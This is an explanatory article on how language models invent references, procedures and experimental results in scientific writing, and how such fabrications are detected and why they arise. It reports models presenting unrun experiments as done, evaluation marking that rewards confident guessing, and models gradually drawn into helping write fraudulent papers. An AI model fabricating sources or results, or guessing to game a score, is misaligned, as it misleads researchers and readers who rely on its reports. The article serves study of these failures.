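# Fabricated experimental procedures and references from language models in scientific research

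## What do language models fabricate when they write about experiments?

A language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, and scientists now use them to find literature, draft papers and plan laboratory work. A model may list a paper that nobody published, or describe a laboratory procedure that no source contains and give results as if someone had followed it. Much of the literature uses the term hallucination for this, and some uses fabrication. Both terms describe the text, without implying that the program meant to deceive anyone.

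### Writing from memory and writing from documents

Developers build a language model by having a program predict each next piece of text, a word or part of a word, throughout an enormous collection of writing. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, to make the piece that actually came next slightly more probable. The weights normally stay fixed after training. When a user types a question, the program computes a probability for every possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

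A language model doesn't look anything up as it predicts each word. Its weights hold traces of the training text rather than a collection of articles. The reference for a famous paper appears so many times in that text that a model can often reproduce it exactly. For an obscure paper, the model still produces a surname, a year and a journal, because those usually come next in a reference list, but they may not belong together.

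The training text also includes false statements, opinions and creative writing, as Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute point out in work summarized in the University of Oxford's *Large Language Models pose risk to science with false answers*. They object to using a model as a store of knowledge. They advise giving it vetted information and asking it only to transform that information, such as by turning bullet points into a conclusion.

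Retrieval automates part of that advice. Software fetches documents or database records and gives them to the model before or while it writes. Aaron Tay, head of data services at Singapore Management University's library, describes a design that several academic search tools appear to share. The software searches a catalogue such as OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly works, and labels each record it finds (R1, R2 and so on). The model drafts an answer from those records and attaches the labels to its claims. Ordinary program code then checks the draft's labels against the retrieved records. If any label has no match, the model has to draft again. If all of them match, the code fills in the references from the catalogue. A nonexistent paper is therefore very unlikely to appear in the answer unless the catalogue itself lists it. However, the model still predicts what to say about each paper,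 and the code does not check those claims.

A chatbot with web search offers a weaker guarantee, because it may still write the reference itself after searching. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three such models the titles and authors of 931 papers and asked for a full bibliographic record of each. The models searched the web in 97.4% of cases. They got 92.7% of the details right for much-cited older papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely on what they learned in training even when they can search. That probably explains part of the gap, but search engines may also index new papers poorly, which is the explanation the study offers for a drop in accuracy between 2025 and 2026 papers.

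### What a reference and a protocol contain

A reference has a fixed set of fields, which *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) lists as title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year, identifiers and minor details such as page numbers. The most useful identifier is the DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that should lead to one specific publication. These fields let readers confirm that the evidence exists and trace a finding back to its data, and they give credit to whoever did the work (*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, 2026).

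One wrong field makes a bibliographic record wrong, so the share of correct fields can overstate a model's accuracy. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test, 83.6% of all fields were correct, but only 50.9% of records were correct in every field. If the errors had fallen at random, fewer than a quarter of the records would have been fully correct. The errors cluster instead, and a wrong author or year usually comes with a wrong venue and DOI, which suggests that the model has given the record of a different paper.

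A protocol is a written laboratory procedure that, like a recipe, gives materials, quantities, conditions and steps in order. *Using semantics for representing experimental protocols* describes a 90-step protocol for ChIP-chip, a technique for finding where proteins bind to DNA, that uses more than 30 reagents and 10 devices. Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho (2018), in *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences*, examined 530 protocols and drew up a checklist of 17 elements. It covers the sample, the equipment and its settings, the reagents, the timing of steps and the consumables. "Filter paper" is too vague a description of a consumable, but a manufacturer and catalogue number is enough. The checklist also covers where the protocol came from and whether it modifies an earlier one.

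Public databases list the correct value for nearly every field of a published paper's reference, but not for most values in a protocol. An incubation time, for example, can suit one cell line and ruin another, and no registry lists the right time for each. Published protocols also omit details. Giraldo and colleagues quote an instruction to store samples at room temperature until digestion, with no temperature in degrees and no duration. If a model supplies the missing figures, they may come from a source or may be made up.

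### Five kinds of failure

Suppose a teacher asks a chatbot how to grow large alum crystals for a school display and wants sources. Every name and number in this example is invented.

- A fabricated reference is an entry for a work that does not exist. The chatbot lists "Varga and Holm (2016), Seed orientation in alum crystals", and no such article exists.
- A corrupted reference is an entry for a real work with wrong details. Lindqvist did publish an article on cooling rates in 2009. The chatbot gives the right title and author but the year 2012, with a DOI that leads to an article about cement.
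- An unsupported citation cites a real work for a claim or procedure that the work does not contain. The chatbot cites Lindqvist, with every detail correct, for the claim that stirring makes crystals clearer. Lindqvist never stirred anything.
- A fabricated procedure presents experimental steps as established, sourced or carried out when they are not. "The standard method is to hold the solution at 41 °C for seventeen hours", writes the chatbot, and there is no such standard method.
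- A report of an experiment that was never run supplies the outcome as well. "In our trial, eleven of twelve crystals came out clear", and nobody grew any crystals.

The last two overlap when a model describes invented steps as something it did, but they are worth separating because checking them requires different records. A reader can search the literature to see whether a method is established, but needs laboratory notes or computer logs to confirm that a trial took place.

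Studies also differ on where to draw the line between a fabricated and a corrupted reference. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the entry still points to the same work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different real one. Naboulsi concedes that this line could be called arbitrary, and the alum example is hard to classify under it because the title leads to Lindqvist's work and the DOI to one on cement. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, would not count that entry, because its definition requires that repeated manual searches fail to find the work. Li and colleagues would count it, since they class even a single wrong year or DOI as a hallucination. *CiteAudit* (2026) has a category for DOIs that belong to another work, but accepts a year that differs only because a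 preprint came out before the final version. Two studies can therefore report quite different rates for the same reference list.

### A right answer with a wrong source, and the reverse

These failures can occur separately. The chatbot could give the teacher a good recipe and credit it to Varga and Holm, who do not exist. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports a similar real case. Asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines, a model wrote that efficacy against symptomatic Covid-19 had stayed at about 91%, which is roughly correct, and named the right trial. But the identifier it attached belongs to an eye study that does not mention a vaccine.

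In Jeong's wider audit, citations to papers that did not support the claim far outnumbered citations that led to no paper. Models produced 4,863 citations while using biomedical search tools, and 0.7% of them led to no paper. Of the rest, 15.9% pointed to a paper that did not support the claim, according to a language model used as a judge. A judge from another model family put that figure at 10.6%.

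The chatbot could also put a fabricated step next to a real reference. It could cite Lindqvist accurately on cooling rates, then add the seventeen-hour hold in the next sentence. A teacher who looks up Lindqvist would find a real article that supports the first sentence, and may well trust the second too.

Some statistical evidence also suggests that these failures are independent, though it is weaker than the evidence from the cases. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) scored 15,000 passages from six models for unverifiable claims, overstatement and false references, and most of the scores barely correlated. But two measures of unverifiable claims also correlated only weakly (0.22), so the low correlations may be due to noisy measurement rather than independent failures.

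### Existence checks and support checks

An existence check tests whether bibliographic records contain the cited work. A person or program looks up the DOI and searches for the title in databases such as Crossref, which registers DOIs, or PubMed, which covers biomedicine. This exposes fabricated references, but it exposes corrupted ones only when an error, such as a dead DOI or garbled title, interferes with the search. A wrong year on a findable paper goes unnoticed unless the checker also compares each field with the record. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (Ali and Elawady, 2026) treats this comparison as a separate stage.

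Ali and Elawady tried both stages on 100 references from student dissertations, after planting 10 nonexistent works and 10 corrupted records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all 10 nonexistent works. Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged 9 and missed one whose title closely resembled a real publication's. The models detected only some of the corrupted records. The pilot is tiny, and Ali and Elawady do not report how many genuine references the models flagged by mistake.

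A failed search does not prove that a reference is fabricated, because mistakes in the reference can keep a search from finding a real work. Tay ran 100 references from two academic search tools through an automated checker, which marked seven as highly suspicious. All seven were real works whose records had missing DOIs, variant titles or other defects. The neutral term for an entry that an automated search cannot link to any known work is "unmatched reference".

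Checking whether a cited work exists cannot catch the other three failures. An unsupported citation passes because the work exists. An invented procedure or result has no catalogue entry to look up.

A support check involves reading the cited work to see whether it says what the text attributes to it. This takes judgment, and the answer is often a matter of degree. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses six grades, from lowest to highest: the source is on an unrelated topic; it is on a related topic but never discusses the claim; the citing author misreports its figures; it states the opposite of the claim; it partially supports the claim, which goes further than the source does; and the citation is fully accurate. Three trained annotators agreed well on these grades, with a kappa of about 0.75 (1 is complete agreement).

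Procedures can be checked in the same way if the source of each step is recorded. *BioMARS 2.0* (2026), a system for planning biological experiments, links every step of a generated protocol to the source sentences behind it and checks any change to a value or unit against them. This makes steps without a source easy to spot, but only a lab test can show whether the protocol works.

When a model claims to have run an experiment, the claim can be checked against the record of the run. *ScientistOne* (2026), an automated research system, checks the numbers and method descriptions in its draft papers against its experiment logs, and drops claims that have no source. It checks citations less thoroughly, by asking a model whether the cited paper's abstract supports the claim. Abstracts rarely contain the details of a procedure, so this would be a poor way to check a method attributed to the cited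 paper.

### Human error and deliberate fraud

People misused sources long before language models existed. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be misquoted and "occasionally even imaginary". *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies covering about 32,000 uses of a source in medical papers. Of these uses, 16.9% were wrong and 8.0% seriously wrong, with no improvement since the 1980s. One paper, for instance, reported 42 patients when its source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The material dates from 1984 to 2022, so language models can have played almost no part in these errors.

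People also make unsupported citations, so one is poor evidence that a model wrote the text. A misspelled author name is also poor evidence, since a reader can still find the paper. A reference to a work that nobody can find is much stronger evidence. People misreport procedures too, and *Reproducibility2020* notes that scientists sometimes modify an established protocol and still write that they followed it "as previously described".

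Some users deliberately ask for false papers, unlike the teacher with the alum crystals, who wanted true answers. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a 2026 test in which Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, and Paul Ginsparg, founder of the preprint server arXiv, gave 13 models requests ranging from naive curiosity to open fraud. GPT-5 refused or redirected every request when asked once. But when a simulated user continued the conversation with replies as mild as "can you tell me more", every model eventually helped with at least some requests.

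Made-up data can also enter a paper through carelessness. arXiv now bans authors for a year if a submission proves beyond dispute that they did not check a model's output. One example of such proof, which 404 Media quotes from the announcement, is a leftover note that "the data in this table is illustrative" and that the author should fill in the real numbers. Here the model has labeled its figures as placeholders, and they become a report of an experiment nobody ran only when the author submits them.

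## Why do fabricated procedures and references look credible?

A fabricated procedure or reference usually contains a good deal of true material, and the true parts are often the easiest to check. For example, in *LLaMP*, Chiang, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, for "a detailed step-by-step procedure and reference" for making lithium iron phosphate (LiFePO4), a battery material. GPT-3.5 gave nine steps and cited a 2008 review article on nanomaterials for lithium batteries, with authors, journal, page numbers and DOI. The review exists, but Chiang and colleagues report that it contains no procedure for making LiFePO4.

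This is a single answer from GPT-3.5, which is long out of date. Chiang and colleagues printed it to show the advantage of their own system, LLaMP, which takes its recipes from a database of published ones. We therefore can't use the answer to estimate how often current models make errors, but it's short enough to check line by line, mostly with a periodic table.

### Checking the battery recipe

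LiFePO4 contains one lithium atom and one iron atom for each phosphate group. Chemists count atoms in moles, and they calculate the weight of one mole of a compound, its molar mass, by adding up the weights of the atoms in its formula. GPT-3.5 gave amounts of three powders for making one mole of LiFePO4.

| Ingredient | Amount in the recipe | True molar mass | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium carbonate (Li2CO3) | 74.55 g | 73.89 g | 36.94 g |
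| Iron(II) acetate (Fe(CH3COO)2) | 173.93 g | 173.93 g | 173.93 g |
| Ammonium dihydrogen phosphate (NH4H2PO4) | 122.00 g | 115.03 g | 115.03 g |

The figure for iron acetate is exactly right, and the molar mass of lithium carbonate is less than 1% off, which would hardly matter on its own. The serious mistake is mixing lithium carbonate one to one with iron acetate. Lithium carbonate contains two lithium atoms, so half of the lithium is excess. The recipe also uses 6% too much phosphate powder, and the next step adds more phosphate as phosphoric acid.

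The wrong numbers look as reliable as the right one. The figure 74.55 matches the molar mass of potassium chloride, a common laboratory salt, to two decimal places. This may be a coincidence, or the model may have reproduced a number that appears often in chemistry texts. Either way, the two decimal places make the number look calculated.

Other problems can be spotted without arithmetic. Step 4 uses the acid to bring the mixture to a pH of around 7, but the water isn't added until step 5, and a dry powder has no meaningful pH. Step 7 heats the mixture to 600–700 °C "for several hours", which is too vague to repeat exactly. The recipe also doesn't specify whether to heat the powder in air or under some other gas.

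Still, much of the recipe is sensible. The three powders supply the lithium, iron and phosphate the product needs, and grinding powders together before heating them is a normal way to make such a material. A careful student might check the iron acetate, find it correct to the second decimal, and skip the lithium carbonate. Another might follow the DOI, find a real review of lithium battery materials, and assume the recipe is somewhere in its 17 pages. Neither student would learn whether the ratio is correct.

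GPT-3.5 made a cruder mistake with yttrium manganese oxide (YMnO3). This compound contains no lithium, but GPT-3.5 listed lithium carbonate or lithium hydroxide as an ingredient and told the user to weigh it out "according to the stoichiometric ratio of YMnO3". It ended with a note that the choice of lithium source might need optimizing. It also listed manganese carbonate but didn't use it in any of the steps.

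The model surrounded these mistakes with good laboratory advice. It recommended grinding the powders to an even mixture, cooling the sample slowly and confirming the result by X-ray diffraction. It also recommended high-purity ingredients to keep out impurities, even though it had just added lithium. Chiang and colleagues call the answer "seemingly correct and verbose". Such advice suits almost any powder recipe, so it isn't evidence that the writer knows this one, even though it sounds like experience.

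The title of a cited paper is also a poor guide to whether the paper contains the recipe. The 2008 review had a fitting title but no recipe. LLaMP's answer about YMnO3 cited a paper whose title names a yttrium aluminum compound instead. That paper may well contain the recipe, because the recipes in LLaMP's database come from the text of published papers, but confirming this would require reading it.

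### How false references borrow from real ones

Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, works on spotting fabricated papers. Early in 2026, Google Scholar notified him that a dental journal had cited him, but he didn't recognize the reference. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. The reference gave the journal as *Nature*, and its DOI did not lead to the preprint (Naddaf and Quill, 2026, *The Growing Problem of Hallucinated Citations*, a feature in *Nature*).

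Cabanac reported the problem on PubPeer, a website for comments on published papers. Two months later, the *International Dental Journal* corrected the reference to cite his preprint. The dental paper was about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices. Brett Duane, one of its authors, told Naddaf and Quill that the team had also used ChatGPT to look for references, which were "all independently reviewed and verified". He said a language model had suggested the incorrect reference, which slipped in during drafting and did not affect the conclusions.

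This reference is somewhere between fabricated and corrupted. Cabanac could spot it because he knew what he had published. A dentist reading the paper would have seen only a real researcher's name and a famous journal.

Naddaf and Quill also examine a reference that a model produced in a 2025 experiment. It credits Schleider, Abel and Weisz with a 2022 article, "Single-session interventions for mental health", in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The article does not exist, but Schleider has published on single-session interventions for teenagers, and Abel and Weisz have both published with Schleider. The volume number fits the year, the page numbers fit the volume, and the DOI, though it leads nowhere, begins like the journal's real ones. Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI makes software for checking citations, calls references assembled this way "Frankenstein" citations.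 A specialist may find this one more convincing than a newcomer, because the specialist recognizes the names.

False references also seem to name well-known researchers more often than real references do. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, compared references in arXiv preprints that match no known work with real references from the same month and field. They estimate that the authors named in AI-generated references are 22.2% less likely to match any real researcher's publication record, so many of the names are probably invented. The named authors who do match real researchers have 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in real references. These are statistical estimates, because Zhao and colleagues did not try to decide whether a model had invented each individual reference.

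Samar Ansari's *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* sorts 100 false references from 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. The company GPTZero had found the references with its citation-checking software and confirmed by hand that they were false. Ansari classed 66 as entirely invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. One of the mixtures lists nine researchers who did write a paper together in 2020, but gives the wrong title, volume and page numbers for that paper. Of the other seven references, four mainly misused a real identifier, two contained unfilled placeholders, and one combined a plausible title with the name of a researcher who had written similar work.

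Ansari then gave each of the 100 references a second label, marking 63 for a title that suits the field and 29 for a working identifier that belongs to a different paper. One reference, for example, describes a nonexistent method for annotating videos and gives an arXiv number that leads to a real preprint by other people. Ansari concludes that every reference combined several faults, and that these combinations explain why expert reviewers missed them.

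That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Ansari did all the coding alone and gave every reference a second label, so the finding that all of them had at least two faults follows partly from the method. The sample also contains only references that got past the reviewers. Without references that reviewers caught for comparison, there is no way to tell whether a fitting title or a working link helped these references get past them.

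Some of the references weren't plausible. One gave its author as "Firstname Lastname" and noted that its web address was "to be updated". It still reached publication, though three to five experts reviewed each NeurIPS paper. Probably nobody read that part of the reference list with any care, since the reference was too obviously fake to have passed as a real one.

### Why readers' checks miss them

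Ansari suggests that a reviewer short of time relies on quick checks of whether the title suits the field, the link opens, and the authors' names are familiar. The invented article on single-session interventions would pass the title and name checks, and a reference with another paper's identifier would pass the link check.

Checking only the title is an especially weak test of a reference. In earlier studies that Rao and Callison-Burch review, the title was consistently the most accurate part of models' references to real papers, and the DOI was the least accurate.

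Spot checks are unlikely to help much either, because most affected papers contain very few false references. Of the 53 NeurIPS papers, 49 had only one or two. If one of a paper's 50 references is false, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If two are false, the chance of finding at least one is only 19%. Zhao and colleagues also found false references spread thinly across a far larger collection of papers.

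A survey in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how often researchers check references. It covered 97 researchers, mostly in AI and computer security, and 94 responses were kept. Of the 75 respondents who used AI tools, 65 said they always look up a reference from such a tool, even if it appears perfect. But 39 of the 94 admitted that they had pasted a reference record from the internet without checking it, 26 of them rarely and 13 frequently.

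Xu and colleagues suspect from this mismatch that people overstate how careful they are. That may be true, but the two answers don't contradict each other, because one question was about references that an AI tool suggests and the other was about records from anywhere on the internet. A researcher could confirm on Google Scholar that a paper exists, click the "Cite" button and paste the result without reading it. That button was the main source of reference details for 61 of the 84 people who answered a question about it.

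Reviewers reported checking much less. Of the 30 who answered, only 7 said they go through the references carefully, while 18 skim them and 5 don't look at them. When asked what they look for, 28 chose missing related work and only 10 chose whether the cited papers exist. Only 2 frequently click on a DOI to confirm that it leads to a paper. The sample is tiny, but the answers fit what happened at NeurIPS.

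Of the 94 respondents, 86 considered authors primarily responsible for making sure that references are genuine and 3 named reviewers, so most would probably say that checking is someone else's job. It is reasonable to blame authors for false references, but if others leave the checking to them, few people later in the publication process are looking for the ones they miss.

Even a failed check often has an innocent explanation. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested web addresses cited by ten AI systems with web search. Depending on the system, 5–18% of the addresses did not work. Some had led to real pages that have since disappeared. Others, 3–13% of all the addresses tested, had no record in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and probably never existed. A user who clicks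 on a dead link can't tell which kind it is.

When an AI tool gives them a broken link or DOI, 45 of the 75 AI users in Xu and colleagues' survey assume that the paper exists and search for it by hand, while 24 assume that the tool made it up. Two keep the citation but delete the DOI, which removes the best clue that something is wrong.

Researchers may not suspect that a paper is nonexistent when they can't find its full text, because they are used to real papers that they can't open. Many are behind paywalls or exist only in print. In the same survey, 38 of 84 respondents said that they would cite a paper based on its abstract or title if they couldn't find the full text, though most of them would do so only if necessary.

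### How a nonexistent paper gets a catalogue entry

Searching for the title remains a much better test than judging by appearance, but its reliability depends on the catalogue, and Google Scholar lists some works that don't exist. Tay's *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* explains how they get there. Google Scholar's software collects papers, extracts their reference lists and tries to match each reference to a work it already holds. If it finds no match, it may create an entry from the reference alone, marked "CITATION". The entry has no abstract and usually no link to a text, but it shows how many papers have cited the work.

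These entries are a legitimate way to collect citations to an old book that exists only in print, or to a blog post that Google Scholar wouldn't normally cover. But the software creates them from references alone, and a reference to a fabricated article looks the same as one to a forgotten book. Tay guesses that several papers must cite a work before it gets an entry. If so, every author who copies a false reference brings it closer to being listed, and once it's listed, more people will find and cite it.

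Tay looked into a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations. Its supposed authors are real and have written on related topics. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the reference may have begun as a human mistake, such as combining two real papers into one reference. Tay is cautious about this because the citing papers come from poor sources and their dates may be wrong.

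Tay then asked the free version of ChatGPT, which could search the web, to find the paper. It replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal, but that page only cited the same nonexistent paper. A paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the reference, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. Library software can also turn such a reference into what looks like a normal catalogue record, from which a reader can request a copy.

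An error can spread this way without a language model. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a real machine learning paper in 16 conference papers. They traced the error to OpenReview, a website many AI conferences use for peer review, whose citation button returned the wrong title. An author who doubted the title and searched for it could have found other published papers using it and taken them as confirmation.

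It isn't always clear how a false reference got from one paper to another. One of the NeurIPS references had already appeared in an early version of another group's preprint, which that group later corrected. Ansari thinks a language model learned it from the preprint during training. Tay doubts that such errors are common enough in training text to have much effect. A simpler possibility is that the NeurIPS authors, or a model searching the web for them, copied it from the preprint's reference list.

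The problem appears to be growing. Zhao and colleagues searched four collections, covering preprints in several fields and published biomedical papers, for references that match no real publication but that Google Scholar shows other papers have also cited. The rate of such references has risen steeply since 2024 in all four collections. The study may undercount false references, because it accepts any title, even a fabricated one, as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it.

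Some other catalogues are safer. According to Tay, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar don't seem to create entries for references they can't match. But if their matching is too loose, they may attach a false reference to a real paper with a similar title and add to that paper's citation count.

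## Why do models produce them?

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral thesis. Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI, completed the thesis, "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning", at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. Each chatbot gave a different made-up title that suited his field. ChatGPT gave the right university but the wrong year, DeepSeek placed the thesis at Harvard in 2005, and Llama placed it at MIT in 2007.

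Researchers have suggested several causes for these fabrications. They have proved a theorem about one and measured the effects of some others, but part of the explanation is still conjecture.

### Rare facts

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model that predicts text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every statement in the training text is true.

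Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. A base model can do the sorting too, if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that the model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting, on a test where half the statements are false. A stranger's name gives no clue to their birthday, so the model sorts statements about birthdays missing from its training text wrongly half the time. Doubling that gives an error rate of about 100%, so a model that states such birthdays will almost always be wrong.

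A second theorem gives a figure for arbitrary facts like these. It assumes that every question has one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others. The training text contains N examples, each pairing a question with its correct answer or with "I don't know". Let s be the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

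error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model and the training text give the answers that the model assigns a high probability to.

The share of facts that appear only once in the training text, s, is an estimate of how often a question will come up that the text never answered. The method goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once on the list, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The model can only guess at answers that were missing from its training text, so the theorem holds even if it remembers every fact it saw once.

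For birthdays, m is 364, so the second term is about half a percentage point. If s is 20% and δ = 0, then with a million training examples the third term is 11.8 percentage points, and the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 7.7%. With 100 million examples, the third term shrinks to 1.5 points and the guaranteed minimum rises to 18%. The popular summary, that a base model's error rate is at least s, is therefore a good approximation only for very large training texts.

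A model can escape the bound by having a large δ. If it answered every question with "I don't know", it would make no errors but would no longer match the training text, which contains answers to questions. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Post-training optimizes for other objectives and may undo this. Kalai and colleagues therefore consider hallucinations inevitable only in base models. They point out that a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could respond "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate.

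Vempala calls the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk that shares the paper's title, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship in small simulations. Hallucinations rose roughly linearly from about zero as the share of facts seen once grew. They then gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total. This made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, as the δ term would suggest.

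Kalai and Vempala had references to nonexistent articles in mind when they published an earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). But the theorem fits only some parts of a reference. Page numbers and the last digits of a DOI are almost as arbitrary as a birthday. A title is much less arbitrary because it describes the paper, and the volume number often follows from the year. A request for five papers on a topic also has many correct answers, so a model could avoid errors by naming only famous ones. The theorem therefore can't predict what share of a reference list will be false. It does suggest that models will make the most errors with rarely mentioned papers, and experiments support this.

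Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had wrong details, and 17 matched no paper. Niimi then scored how similar each reference to a real paper was to the paper's true record, with 1 as a perfect match. The score rose by about 0.2 with each tenfold increase in the paper's citation count. The score is lenient, since a reference with invented co-authors, journal and page numbers still got 0.8.

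Niimi concludes that GPT-4.1 reproduces references almost word for word once a paper has about 1,200 citations. This can't be a firm rule, because the four errors that Niimi prints in detail all concern papers with more than 2,600 citations, including one with almost 20,000. Citation counts also only approximate how often a paper appears in the training text, which OpenAI does not publish.

Models are also more likely to invent references when asked about recent work or unfamiliar topics. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields. Every model invented a larger share of its references when asked for recent work than when asked for seminal work. Naser also cites a study by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28–29% on less visible conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

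### Marking that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" where a base model would guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to compare their models discourage this.

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average than answering "I don't know" whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

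A test that gives a point for each correct reference and no penalty for false ones can reward guessing. For example, two models might each be able to give 60 of 100 references correctly without guessing. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses all 40, gets 2 right and scores 62, so it ranks higher even though it has given 38 false references.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower under the grading instructions than a fair answer that includes made-up information.

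Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the test's instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then earns, on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Answering earns more than zero on average only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A guess with a 50% chance of being right earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so abstaining, which scores 0, is better. An answer that is 80% likely to be right earns 0.2 on average and is worth giving. (The paper prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, which contradicts its formula.) Under this rule, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, while the guessing model falls to 62 − 38 × 3 = −52.

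On tests that give no credit for "I don't know", guessing scores better than admitting ignorance, but this doesn't prove that such tests cause chatbots to hallucinate. Proving it would require training similar models under marking rules that do and don't reward guessing, then comparing them, and Kalai and colleagues offer no such experiment. Developers also choose their own rewards for post-training, which need not match the marking of public tests. Still, high scores on these tests help sell models, so developers are probably under pressure to reward guessing. Web search doesn't remove that pressure, because a guess still scores better than admitting that the search found nothing.

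The wording of a request can create similar pressure. Niimi told GPT-4.1 to return references in a fixed format with no explanation. This left little room to express doubt, although the instructions allowed it to leave uncertain fields blank. Asking for exactly five references may have the same effect.

Naser also asked the ten models questions without requesting references, and found no formal citations in any of the 3,030 answers. Naser concludes that requests for references induce hallucinations, and that hallucinations are not "intrinsic" to the models. The result shows that models rarely volunteer references, but the request can't be the whole cause of invented ones, because a model asked for a reference invents one only if it doesn't know a suitable paper and answers anyway. Naser also used stricter rules to detect references in these answers, and those rules would have missed a passing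 mention of a researcher's work.

### References assembled from parts

A reference has several fields, and a model can get any of them wrong. If a model gets each of five fields right 90% of the time, and errors in different fields are independent, it gets all five right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time, so about four references in ten would contain an error.

Treating errors in the five fields as independent is a simplification. If each field is right 90% of the time, the share of completely correct references could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. It is 90% if the model gets every field right in nine references out of ten and every field wrong in the tenth. It is 50% if no reference contains more than one error, because errors in each of the five fields then affect a different 10% of the references.

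Rao and Callison-Burch found that real errors cluster, and Niimi's results suggest one reason. Among the 68 references with some wrong details, those to highly cited papers had more fields right. The more famous a paper is, the easier all of its fields are to predict.

Some parts of a reference are also harder to get right than others. GPT-4.1 began to get titles and first authors right for papers with fairly few citations. It rarely got the full author list or the journal right for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations, and it made mistakes with volume and page numbers even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention titles and first authors in many kinds of text, but rarely give volume and page numbers outside reference lists. This is reasonable, though Niimi did not examine the training text.

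The year was an exception, because its accuracy was unrelated to citation count. Niimi suggests that GPT-4.1 estimates when a topic was popular and picks a year from that period. But GPT-4.1 may simply have copied the year from Niimi's instructions, which asked for "recent" papers and included a template with 2023 filled in. The four errors printed in detail all give the year as 2023, and all four papers are older.

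When a model can't reproduce a complete reference, it can combine pieces of several into what Shockman calls a "Frankenstein" citation. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing method, it listed a nonexistent one that combined the surnames of two real co-authors with the opening words of a paper title by other researchers.

A model can also mix up details of papers it has seen very often. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published two famous articles with nearly identical titles on generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing images. GPT-4.1 gave the right authors and the later article's journal, but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi compares this to a Hopfield network, a simple mathematical model of memory that stores each pattern as a valley in a landscape. Two valleys that lie close together can merge, and the network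 then recalls a blend of both patterns. Niimi doesn't claim to have found such a process inside GPT-4.1.

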